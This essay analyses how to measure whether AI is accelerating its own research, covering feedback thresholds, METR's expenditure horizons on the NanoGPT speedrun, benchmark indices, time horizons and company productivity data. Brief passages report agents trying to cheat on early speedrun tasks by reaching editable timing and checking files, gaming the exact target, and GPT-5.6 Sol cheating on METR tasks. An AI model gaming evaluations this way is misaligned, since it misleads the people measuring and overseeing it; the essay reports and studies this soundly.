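Burtsev set the first date to match surveys of experts and chose the values of a to produce different kinds of behaviour, so the dates are not forecasts. The scenarios do show that feedback can matter even if R never crosses the threshold of 1. With smooth scaling, R never comes close to 1, yet superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier than without feedback. With weak self-amplification, R is above 1 only while x rises from about 0.11 to 0.30, but superintelligence arrives 71 years earlier. Predicting when a particular capability will arrive therefore requires knowing the size of R throughout, including when it is below 1.

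Measuring R within one company may not be enough either, because companies learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have an internal R of 0.8, and each gains another 0.3 from the other's improvements. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but their combined R is 1.1. Burtsev's scenario of an open research community works this way.

### Does Burtsev's threshold depend on the scale?

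Burtsev describes the condition of Cunningham and colleagues as closely related to his own. The two conditions are identical if x is the logarithm of their algorithmic efficiency A and there is no delay. The boost χ × a then equals λ × e × c, the loss σ equals 1 − φ, and dividing the boost by the loss gives the product of the three factors. On these assumptions, the calibration of Cunningham and colleagues corresponds to an R of 0.56.

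Changing the scale of x in a straight line, for instance by using logarithms to base two, makes no difference to R, because it changes the boost and the loss by the same factor. A curved change does make a difference. Let y be the number of times cheaper the tasks have become, so that y = e<sup>x</sup> when they all fall in cost at the same rate. (Here e is the base of natural logarithms.) Ignoring the delay, the reproduction number for y is

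χ × a / (σ − 1)

as long as σ is above one. In the example with a boost of 1.5 and a loss of 2, R rises from 0.75 to 1.5. The system is the same and so is its future, but it is below the threshold when researchers measure x and above it when they measure y.

An R above one for x means that *percentage* reductions in cost are getting faster, whereas for y it means only that *absolute* gains are getting larger, which also happens in ordinary exponential growth. More generally, if the new scale is y = h(x), the loss σ in the formula becomes σ − h″/h′, where h′ and h″ are the first and second derivatives of h. The correction is zero everywhere only if h is a straight line, so a non-linear change of scale can change whether R is above one.

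The feedback condition doesn't require a particular scale for capability, but it still requires one for efficiency. Compute and money are good candidates because they have a true zero and everyone agrees on what it means to halve them. Percentage changes in the compute or money needed are therefore a natural measure, and an acceleration in them means more than an acceleration on an arbitrary index.

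Even so, there is more than one way to measure cost. Gundlach and colleagues found that progress in successive models can look exponential compared with one older algorithm and be zero compared with another. Burtsev's x depends on which tasks are included and how they are weighted. It also cannot include a task that no system could do at any price at the start, because the task's cost would have fallen from infinity. Those tasks may matter most, since a system that makes discoveries its predecessors could not make has done more than cut the cost of old work.

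### Narrow capabilities and temporary spurts

A self-sustaining acceleration in AI research need not spread to everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* capabilities, which determine economic output. Only narrow capabilities drive the feedback loop and appear in the condition for accelerating algorithmic efficiency. AI might keep getting better at speeding up training code, where a computer can check the result, without improving similarly at work that is hard to check or for which there is little data.

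Suppose each one per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the growth rate of efficiency by 0.3 per cent but weakens the effect of efficiency on broad capability by 0.5 per cent. The growth rate of broad capability then falls by 0.2 per cent with each rise, so broad progress slows while algorithmic progress accelerates. Measuring broad capability by its economic value gives this comparison a unit, but it also introduces all the difficulties of using prices.

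Acceleration may also be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55. Making it infinitely efficient would cut the total to 50, so overall efficiency can never more than double. As the improved process uses a smaller share of the compute, improving it further has less effect. A one per cent improvement initially raises overall efficiency by 0.5 per cent, but after the tenfold gain it raises it by only 0.09 per cent.

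Some processes also have little room for improvement. If a program already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed, it can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Such limits could end a growth spurt even if the feedback loop was strong enough at the beginning. In each of Burtsev's scenarios where R rises above one, it later falls below one because further improvements get harder to find. He notes, however, that a new architecture or scientific discovery could raise the limit and start another spurt.

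A single estimate of the loop's strength therefore applies only to the time when researchers made it. A value above one could mean either the start of a long acceleration or a brief burst of easy improvements. To tell which, researchers would have to repeat the estimate as AI improves and find out which parts of the training process are producing the gains and how much more those parts can improve.

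## Experiments that give AI systems a problem and a budget

Yudkowsky's bits depend on how many random attempts it would take to match a result. Measuring how many dollars it would cost people to match it is more practical, and doesn't require listing every possible outcome. Researchers give an AI agent (a system that writes and runs code on its own) a problem with a numerical score, limit its spending, and compare its progress with what people achieve for the same money.

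In *Expenditure horizon*, METR (2026) defines an agent's expenditure horizon on a problem as the budget at which the agent and a human make equal progress. The agent makes more progress than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The definition assumes that agents start fast and then fall behind, as they did on two earlier tests of research skill, RE-Bench and PaperBench.

### Picking the low apples first

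Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain this pattern by comparing an algorithm to an apple tree. The apples are improvements that nobody has found yet. A robot picks cheaply but can reach only the lower branches, while a person can reach the whole tree. If a share λ of the apples is within the robot's reach, the share left on the tree is

λ × e<sup>−(h + a)</sup> + (1 − λ) × e<sup>−h</sup>

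where h is the money spent on the person times the rate at which that money finds apples, and a is the same product for the robot. The first term covers the low apples, which both of them pick, and the second covers the high ones.

Suppose the tree has 100 apples, 40 of them low. The robot picks half of the remaining low apples for every $1,000 spent on it, and the person picks a tenth of all the remaining apples for the same amount.

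| Money spent | Robot alone | Person alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20 apples | 10 apples |
| $2,000 | 30 | 19 |
| $4,000 | 37.5 | 34 |
| $5,000 | 39 | 41 |
| $10,000 | 40 | 65 |

Spending about $4,600 on either the robot or the person gets 38 apples, so about $4,600 is the robot's expenditure horizon. Another $4,600 would get fewer than two more apples from the robot but 24 more from the person. An agent can therefore match one worker even if two runs of the agent would not match two workers.

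A sensible buyer would stop paying for the robot well before its horizon. After about $1,900, the robot has picked 29 apples, and the next dollar would achieve just as much if spent on the person instead. The person would have needed about $3,300 to pick 29 apples, so the robot has saved about $1,400. METR thinks this *cost saving* reflects an agent's economic value somewhat better than the horizon does, but finds it harder to estimate.

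An identical robot tested now on the same tree has a horizon of zero, because the low apples are scarcer and the person picks more at every budget. Earlier work by people doesn't have this effect in the model, because they thin out the low and high apples equally. So an expenditure horizon measured on the latest version of an algorithm mostly shows how far a new agent can reach beyond any agents that developers have already used on it.

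To model self-improvement, Cunningham and Shetty let the robot eat the apples, which makes its successor taller. Suppose an extra centimetre of reach exposes three apples, and each apple adds half a centimetre to the next robot. Each gain in height is then 1.5 times the one before. If an extra centimetre exposes only one apple, each gain is half the one before and growth fades. This is another version of the feedback condition, and it depends on how many improvements lie just above the current robot's reach, which testing the robot alone cannot show.

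### The NanoGPT speedrun

METR tried its measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model about as good as GPT-2 as quickly as possible. The rules fix the hardware (eight Nvidia H100 chips) and how well the finished model must predict text. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 90 seconds.

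To estimate how much human progress costs, METR interviewed two leading contributors. They recalled spending 142 hours on six records, which together made training 9.8 per cent faster. METR also had an AI model estimate the work behind every record, then scaled up the model's figures to match the interviews. METR's final estimate was 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

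This estimate is probably too low. It leaves out the published research that contributors drew on, and the roughly 500 hours that one of them spent thinking about and discussing ideas. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the 24 that METR counted for the average record in its interviews. METR also left out what contributors paid for chips, although it included the cost of the agents' chips.

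Six AI models started from record 78, set in March 2026, and could each spend up to $10,000 over five days. In most runs, experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants will find some that only look faster. When METR timed the agents' programs again, the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. The other four models had horizons of between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real gain of about 1.5 per cent, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent.

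At the wage METR uses, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of work. In the spring, Cunningham and Shetty had loosely estimated that agents could contribute about a week of professional work to such problems, though in another passage they put it at about a month. People have put about $250,000 worth of work into the speedrun, and METR concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on it. People assisted by agents may do better than people or agents alone, but the experiment did not test this.

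The competition's maintainer judged that only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's gain and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth keeping, but the horizons are based on the full gains. The maintainer praised GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. Some of the rejected changes exploited the exact target, for instance by training past the planned end until the model just reached it. Agents also tried to cheat in early versions of the task, so METR moved the clock and the final check into files that the agents could not edit.

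The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress:

| Human cost of a 1 per cent gain | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold rise in the assumed cost makes Opus 4.8's horizon 120 times as long. METR expects comparisons between agents to be more reliable, and says that their order is roughly preserved. But the table has only two agents, and their order reverses at the lowest cost. The ratio of their horizons, which a study of acceleration would need, ranges from 0.75 to 1.5. The $14,400 figure is also more than an agent's whole budget, so it is presumably a price for the agent's final result rather than a point where the two curves met.

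Choosing a starting point for such a study is also difficult. METR first tried record 12, from November 2024, but the models had already learned some of the later records, and one wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements". Starting from such an old record gives newer models an advantage from memory. The models showed no sign of having learned the records after number 78, but by then the code included AI-generated improvements, which should shorten the horizon, as in the apple model. A study that starts from a recent record doesn't count the improvements that earlier agents found.

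METR tested no model newer than Opus 4.8. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 18 models on a related contest to improve the optimiser, the rule that adjusts a model during training. The company reports that its best run with Claude Fable 5 closed 82 per cent of the gap to the human record, compared with 39 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 8 per cent for GPT-5.5. These are the best of several runs, so they may overstate how well the models usually do. Still, Opus 4.8 closed almost five times as much of the gap as GPT-5.5, a much larger lead than in METR's main estimate. Such a difference between two closely related contests is a reason not to treat a score on either as a measure of general optimising ability.

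### A 52-fold speed-up

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic describes giving each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asking it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

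If the original program takes 52 minutes, Mythos Preview's version takes one minute and Opus 4's about 17. Had Anthropic started from a program that took 26 minutes, and had the models ended up with the same two programs, their speed-ups would have been 26 and 1.5, but the ratio between them would still have been about 17. Anthropic says in a footnote that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement, so comparisons on the same code are more informative, and that the figure should not be read as a speed-up of real training. On the speedrun, people had already made training more than 30 times as fast before METR's agents began, which helps to explain why the agents had so little room to improve it.

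The ratio of 17 still depends on measuring speed rather than time saved. Opus 4 saves 35 of the 52 minutes and Mythos Preview saves 51, so by time saved the later model is only about one and a half times as good. The hardware also limits how high a model can score. If the fastest possible version took 52 seconds, no model could score more than 60, and progress would appear to stall just above Mythos Preview's result. With results from only two dates, we can calculate an average rate of growth but can't tell whether the rate is rising.

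Anthropic doesn't state in the article how much computing Claude used on this task, so the result cannot be turned into an expenditure horizon. The human comparison stops at eight hours, and the apple model predicts that agents compare best with humans on such short efforts. Anthropic calls Claude "superhuman" at this kind of work, which is fair for a few hours' work, but the comparison doesn't cover what a good engineer could do in a month.

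The article also reports how much effort humans and AI agents put into another experiment, on how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 per cent means the strong model performs only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent means it performs as well as it does when trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week. A team of Claude agents reached 97 per cent after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. At METR's wage, two 40-hour weeks of human work would cost $12,000, so the agents' score was about four times as high for about 50 per cent more money.

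This is better evidence of ability than the 52-fold speed-up because it allows at least a rough comparison of costs. But people chose the problem and the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. A score of 97 per cent also leaves almost no room for the next generation to show improvement.

### Research without a score

In all these tests, the agents had a number to improve, but in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents only a question. The questions came from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect a change in the character of the data given to a model that analyses tables. Agents running on Opus 4.8 had six days,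 $3,000 to run the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who had submitted the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections. The agents did much better at the engineering. They repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

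The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned about 40 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data, failed, and wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work, a conclusion its reviewer called "a huge leap". The agents also consulted AI reviewers, which found many of the faults the authors later found. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but never started again with a new approach.

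Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a larger budget would probably have made little difference. The researchers also tried GPT-5.6 Sol on the question about tables. It spent its whole budget in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left, and its paper had most of the same faults.

The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on their own answers, which may have biased them against a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. The rejections are convincing as a judgement on these agents in mid-2026, but they are little evidence of how long the weakness will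 last.

How much this weakness matters depends on where progress in AI comes from. Anthropic argues that ideas like the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues accept that faster AI research may not require the open-ended skills they tested. But rare ideas can still account for most of the gains. Gundlach and colleagues traced most past progress to the Transformer and one other change. On the speedrun, human contributors introduced a new optimiser called Muon that cut training time by 21 per cent in one step, and developers later used it in far larger models. The AI contributions to the speedrun that Cunningham and Shetty describe were improvements of about 1 per cent each. An agent could therefore become excellent at improving a fixed score and still contribute little to the largest advances.

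### What the designs measure well

METR's design does best on the requirements for resources and scale. It counts the cost of the agent's computing and values the result at what it would have cost to have people produce it. This makes the scale meaningful but ties it to the labour market, so if engineers' wages doubled, every agent with a positive horizon would appear more capable.

No existing design combines this with generality. Kirgis and colleagues' grades reflect judgement and choice of method, which the speed tests don't measure, but a grade out of 6 only provides a ranking. Their method is also slow to repeat, since each test needs an unpublished paper and days of an expert's time. METR's runs took five days each, which is quick enough to track growth over months.

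The expenditure horizon exists only while agents eventually fall behind people as budgets grow. An agent that stayed ahead at every budget would have no horizon, and METR would then measure what it costs the agent to gain another 1 per cent. That cost could keep falling from one generation to the next, so researchers could still track progress on problems that had room for improvement.

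## What benchmark series and laboratory records show

An expenditure horizon covers one agent working on one problem. People who claim that AI progress as a whole is speeding up usually point to longer records. Some combine many public tests over several years, and others come from AI companies that track their own research. The most cited public series are the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon.

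### One score from many benchmarks

A benchmark, or fixed set of test problems, is useful for only part of AI's history, because early models fail almost every problem and later ones solve almost all of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain how to join many benchmarks into one scale, the method behind Epoch AI's index. They assume that each model has a single capability C and that each benchmark has a difficulty D on the same scale. A model's expected score is then

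score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the slope α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4o (capability 1.77) should score 33 per cent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2.22) should score 66 per cent, and GPT-5 (2.65) should score 88 per cent.

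Ho and colleagues find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared, because other models were tested on both. The scores do not determine the scale's zero or unit. For example, adding 1 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a fairly easy test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. The published index stretches and shifts this scale so that GPT-5 scores about 150.

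The dates of the models play no part in the calculation, so it is a real finding that the best models have risen along a nearly straight line. But the straightness depends on the choice of scale. If X = e<sup>C</sup> and Y = e<sup>D</sup>, the formula becomes

score = X<sup>α</sup> / (X<sup>α</sup> + Y<sup>α</sup>)

The X scale predicts exactly the same scores, so the test results cannot favour one scale over the other. On the X scale, however, the same models improve exponentially. The two scales are related in the same way as Elo ratings and winning odds in chess.

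Benchmark series can show whether a single number describes a model well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula accounts for 71 per cent of the variation in scores on average. Some of the errors follow a pattern. Claude models tend to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models tend to do the opposite.

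### Turning success rates into a length of time

METR also fits an S-shaped curve, but it measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed people with relevant expertise on three sets of tasks, because no existing set was both easy enough for old models and hard enough for new ones. The easiest tasks take a person a few seconds. The hardest, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, include research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

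According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean (an average on a logarithmic scale) of the times of everyone who succeeded. It excludes people who gave up, answered wrongly or ran out of time, so a task that only the fastest people complete can look shorter than it is.

METR then gives a model the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If t is the human time for a task, the curve says that

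odds of success = (h/t)<sup>β</sup>

where β is a slope and h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. Suppose h is 60 minutes and β is 1. On a 60-minute task the odds are even. On a 15-minute task they are four to one, or 80 per cent, and on a four-hour task the model succeeds 20 per cent of the time. The same model therefore has a horizon of 60 minutes at 50 per cent success and 15 minutes at 80 per cent.

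In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a model that fails half the time is not reliable. His objection is a good reason not to read a 16-hour horizon as the ability to replace two days of an engineer's work. It matters less for tracking growth if horizons at different success rates grow at the same pace, but they do not always do so.

Nathan Witkin argues more broadly in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks differ from real work, because they are scored automatically, involve no other people or agents, and few have severe penalties for mistakes. He also thinks METR timed too few people and recruited too many of them from its own network. METR acknowledges the differences from real work, which limit what a time horizon can show about AI research, since much of that research can't be scored automatically.

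### A straight line and an exponential

Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's horizons and found that

horizon in minutes ≈ e<sup>3.69C − 4.58</sup>

The table applies this formula to four models. The last column gives METR's measurements, two of them as reported by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Capability C | Horizon from the formula | Horizon METR measured |
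|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 50 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | about 180 minutes |

Some of the match is expected, because Ho and colleagues used most of METR's models to find the formula. Still, the formula accounts for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

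Each time C rises by 0.19, the horizon doubles, so linear growth in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. The best models gained 0.55 units of C a year, which implies a doubling every 4.1 months (the paper's main text gives about five).

The published index leads to much the same result. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that about five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. Epoch AI puts the recent rise of the index at about 14 points a year, which would be 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. A rise of 14 points a year and a doubling every four months therefore describe the same trend in different units, and neither implies that progress is getting faster.

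### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Kwa, West and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though they suspected a faster trend since 2024. With a new set of tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with 109 days on the old tasks. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55 and 11 per cent, which steepened the trend even though the models had not changed. By Naam's rule of thumb, an 89-day doubling time would correspond to about 20 index points a year, well above the 14 or 15 that Epoch AI measures. Later estimates of the doubling time, at around four months, fit the index better.

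Epoch AI also tested directly for a change in the pace of progress, and found a speed-up in three of four measures. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can train models on such problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. The test might have missed one there, because WeirdML V2 had only about a year of data from before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The evidence for faster progress in 2024 is fairly good, but only for work that is easy to check.

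METR's scale may have exaggerated the change. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, William Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. He found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023, and o1 had one of 40 minutes in December 2024. The leading models made the easier gain at about the time progress seemed to speed up.

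Beyond 30 minutes, each doubling of the horizon again requires a larger gain in ability. If METR's horizons keep doubling at the same pace, ability as Fithian measures it must therefore be growing faster than it did on the easy stretch.

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, extends the objection about units to every measure of AI and concludes that nobody can say whether capability itself is growing exponentially. He is right about the overall shape of the curve, but comparing several companies can help distinguish a real change of pace from a distortion in the scale. If their trend lines all bend at the same score but in different years, the scale is probably distorted at that score. If the lines all bend in the same year but at different scores, the companies have probably found a faster way to make progress.

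### When models outgrow the tests

Both methods need some tasks that a model can do and some that it cannot. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. Cotra adds that the suite contains few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long people would need for them. Opus 4.6 appeared to be above the trend, but Lee points out that this could be a statistical accident. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found it slightly above the trend at 50 per cent success and on or just below it at 80 per cent.

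Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. In June 2026, METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. It considered none of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 18 months of progress at the usual pace, so a scoring decision can change the measured horizon by more than a new generation of models does.

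Another suite tests what models can do without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved nearly all of it, so *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* could only place the model's time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour. Even the low end of that range means faster progress than the researchers' median forecast, which was that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028, but the range is too wide to show how much faster.

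The index is also less certain at the high end of its scale. When few models do well on a new benchmark, its difficulty is hard to estimate, and Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates it. When Anthropic calculated its own version of the index for Claude Mythos Preview, most of the benchmarks were below the model's level, according to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

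METR has since added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These tasks resemble real research more closely than the old ones, but they take longer to mark, and a verdict of "not useful" cannot show whether the next model has come closer to producing a useful design.

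### How much of the work AI does

AI companies can observe the research itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its shared programs in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This is a large change in how people work, but it does not show how much faster they work. The share also cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it must level off even if progress keeps speeding up.

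The amount of code has no such limit. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this implies each researcher achieves more than twice as much, if a line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree.

The argument depends on how important code is to research and how much each line is worth, as a simple production function shows. Suppose research output is proportional to code<sup>s</sup> × other work<sup>1−s</sup>, where s is the importance of code. If s is one third and the other work stays the same, eight times as much code doubles the output. If AI writes wordier programs, so that each line is worth half as much, output rises by a factor of 1.6. If s is one half and each line keeps its full value, output rises by a factor of 2.8.

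Anthropic's *R&D Automation Index*, published in September 2026, covers more than coding. It estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The figure rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so a change in how they judge the work could shift the figure even if the work stayed the same.

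Extrapolating the figure also requires a choice of scale. Suppose it started at exactly 1 per cent. If it keeps gaining 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 51 per cent in February 2027. If instead the odds (the share Claude leads divided by the rest) keep multiplying by the same factor, it will reach 92 per cent by then. Two readings are too few to tell which pattern is right, and neither pattern measures the speed of research, because Claude might lead a task that people could have done just as quickly.

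### Asking researchers how much AI helps

Researchers use surveys to estimate uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a person's output. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 in March 2027. By these estimates, annual growth in uplift would slow from 54 per cent to 25 per cent. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects that they had in mind its earlier finding that people's impressions of their own productivity can differ from the measured effect.

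A controlled experiment would be more reliable, but the popularity of AI makes one hard to run. METR began its second study of software developers in August 2025, with 10 people from its first study and 47 new ones. METR (2026) found that the study lost some developers and tasks because it restricted the use of AI, and the speed-up could be much higher among those. This bias is likely to grow as AI becomes more useful, so such an experiment could show a flat trend while the real speed-up was rising.

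Estimates from inside Anthropic are far higher. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, staff who used the company's best unreleased model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because faster individuals do not make the whole company equally fast. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them.

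OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. If output is proportional to team size, a team that values the agents as much as those staff is about 1.7 times as productive per person with the agents. The trade was hypothetical, but thinking about a concrete loss may produce more sober answers than estimating a productivity multiplier.

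### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for research speed, which Luisa Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. It said in its August 2026 risk report that it had not reached this threshold, and said so again in September in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

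Much of the public evidence is a *slope ratio*. Anthropic plots its models' scores on its own version of the Epoch index, fits one straight line up to a chosen date and another after it, and divides the second slope by the first. The ratio can depend heavily on the date. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports a ratio of 1.86 for Claude Mythos Preview when the break is at Opus 4.5 (growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year), and 4.28 when it is at Opus 4.6, only two months before Mythos Preview (15.7 to 67.4 points a year). A second line that covers so short a time mostly measures how good one model is, and cannot show whether the new pace will last.

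METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had given a ratio of 1.7. The estimate rose to 1.9 because METR included models that Anthropic had not released.

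Whether this crosses Anthropic's line depends on how much of the increase AI caused. METR's best guess is about 80 per cent. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would then have raised it to about 1.7, because 80 per cent of the 0.9 increase is 0.72. If the pace rose to 3, AI alone would have raised it to 2.6, and if it rose to 1.3, to about 1.2. METR's figures are therefore compatible with either answer. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the line.

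METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, but other explanations remain possible. Naam argues that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This does not contradict METR's finding, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own reservations that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the ratio.

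Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised an analysis of where Anthropic stands against its policy. For now, the claim about AI's share relies largely on METR's judgement, though METR had far better access than any other outside group.

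Even a ratio of exactly 2 would not show that the acceleration was self-sustaining, because it measures a single change of pace at a company whose staff and computing power were still growing.

### Success on real research tasks

OpenAI reports that its agents' estimated success rate on everyday research tasks rose between March and October 2026, from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

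Naam uses such records to challenge the benchmarks. In September he argued from OpenAI's earlier figures that performance had risen but was not improving any faster. By November he had data from both OpenAI and Google, and estimated that AI agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The time horizons inferred from the Epoch index were 33 and 41 times as long.

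Part of this gap arises because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer. Naam notes that someone who knows the particular code might be up to ten times as fast. Allowing for the full factor of ten leaves a gap of three or four times. At a doubling every four months, real work would then be seven or eight months behind the benchmark.

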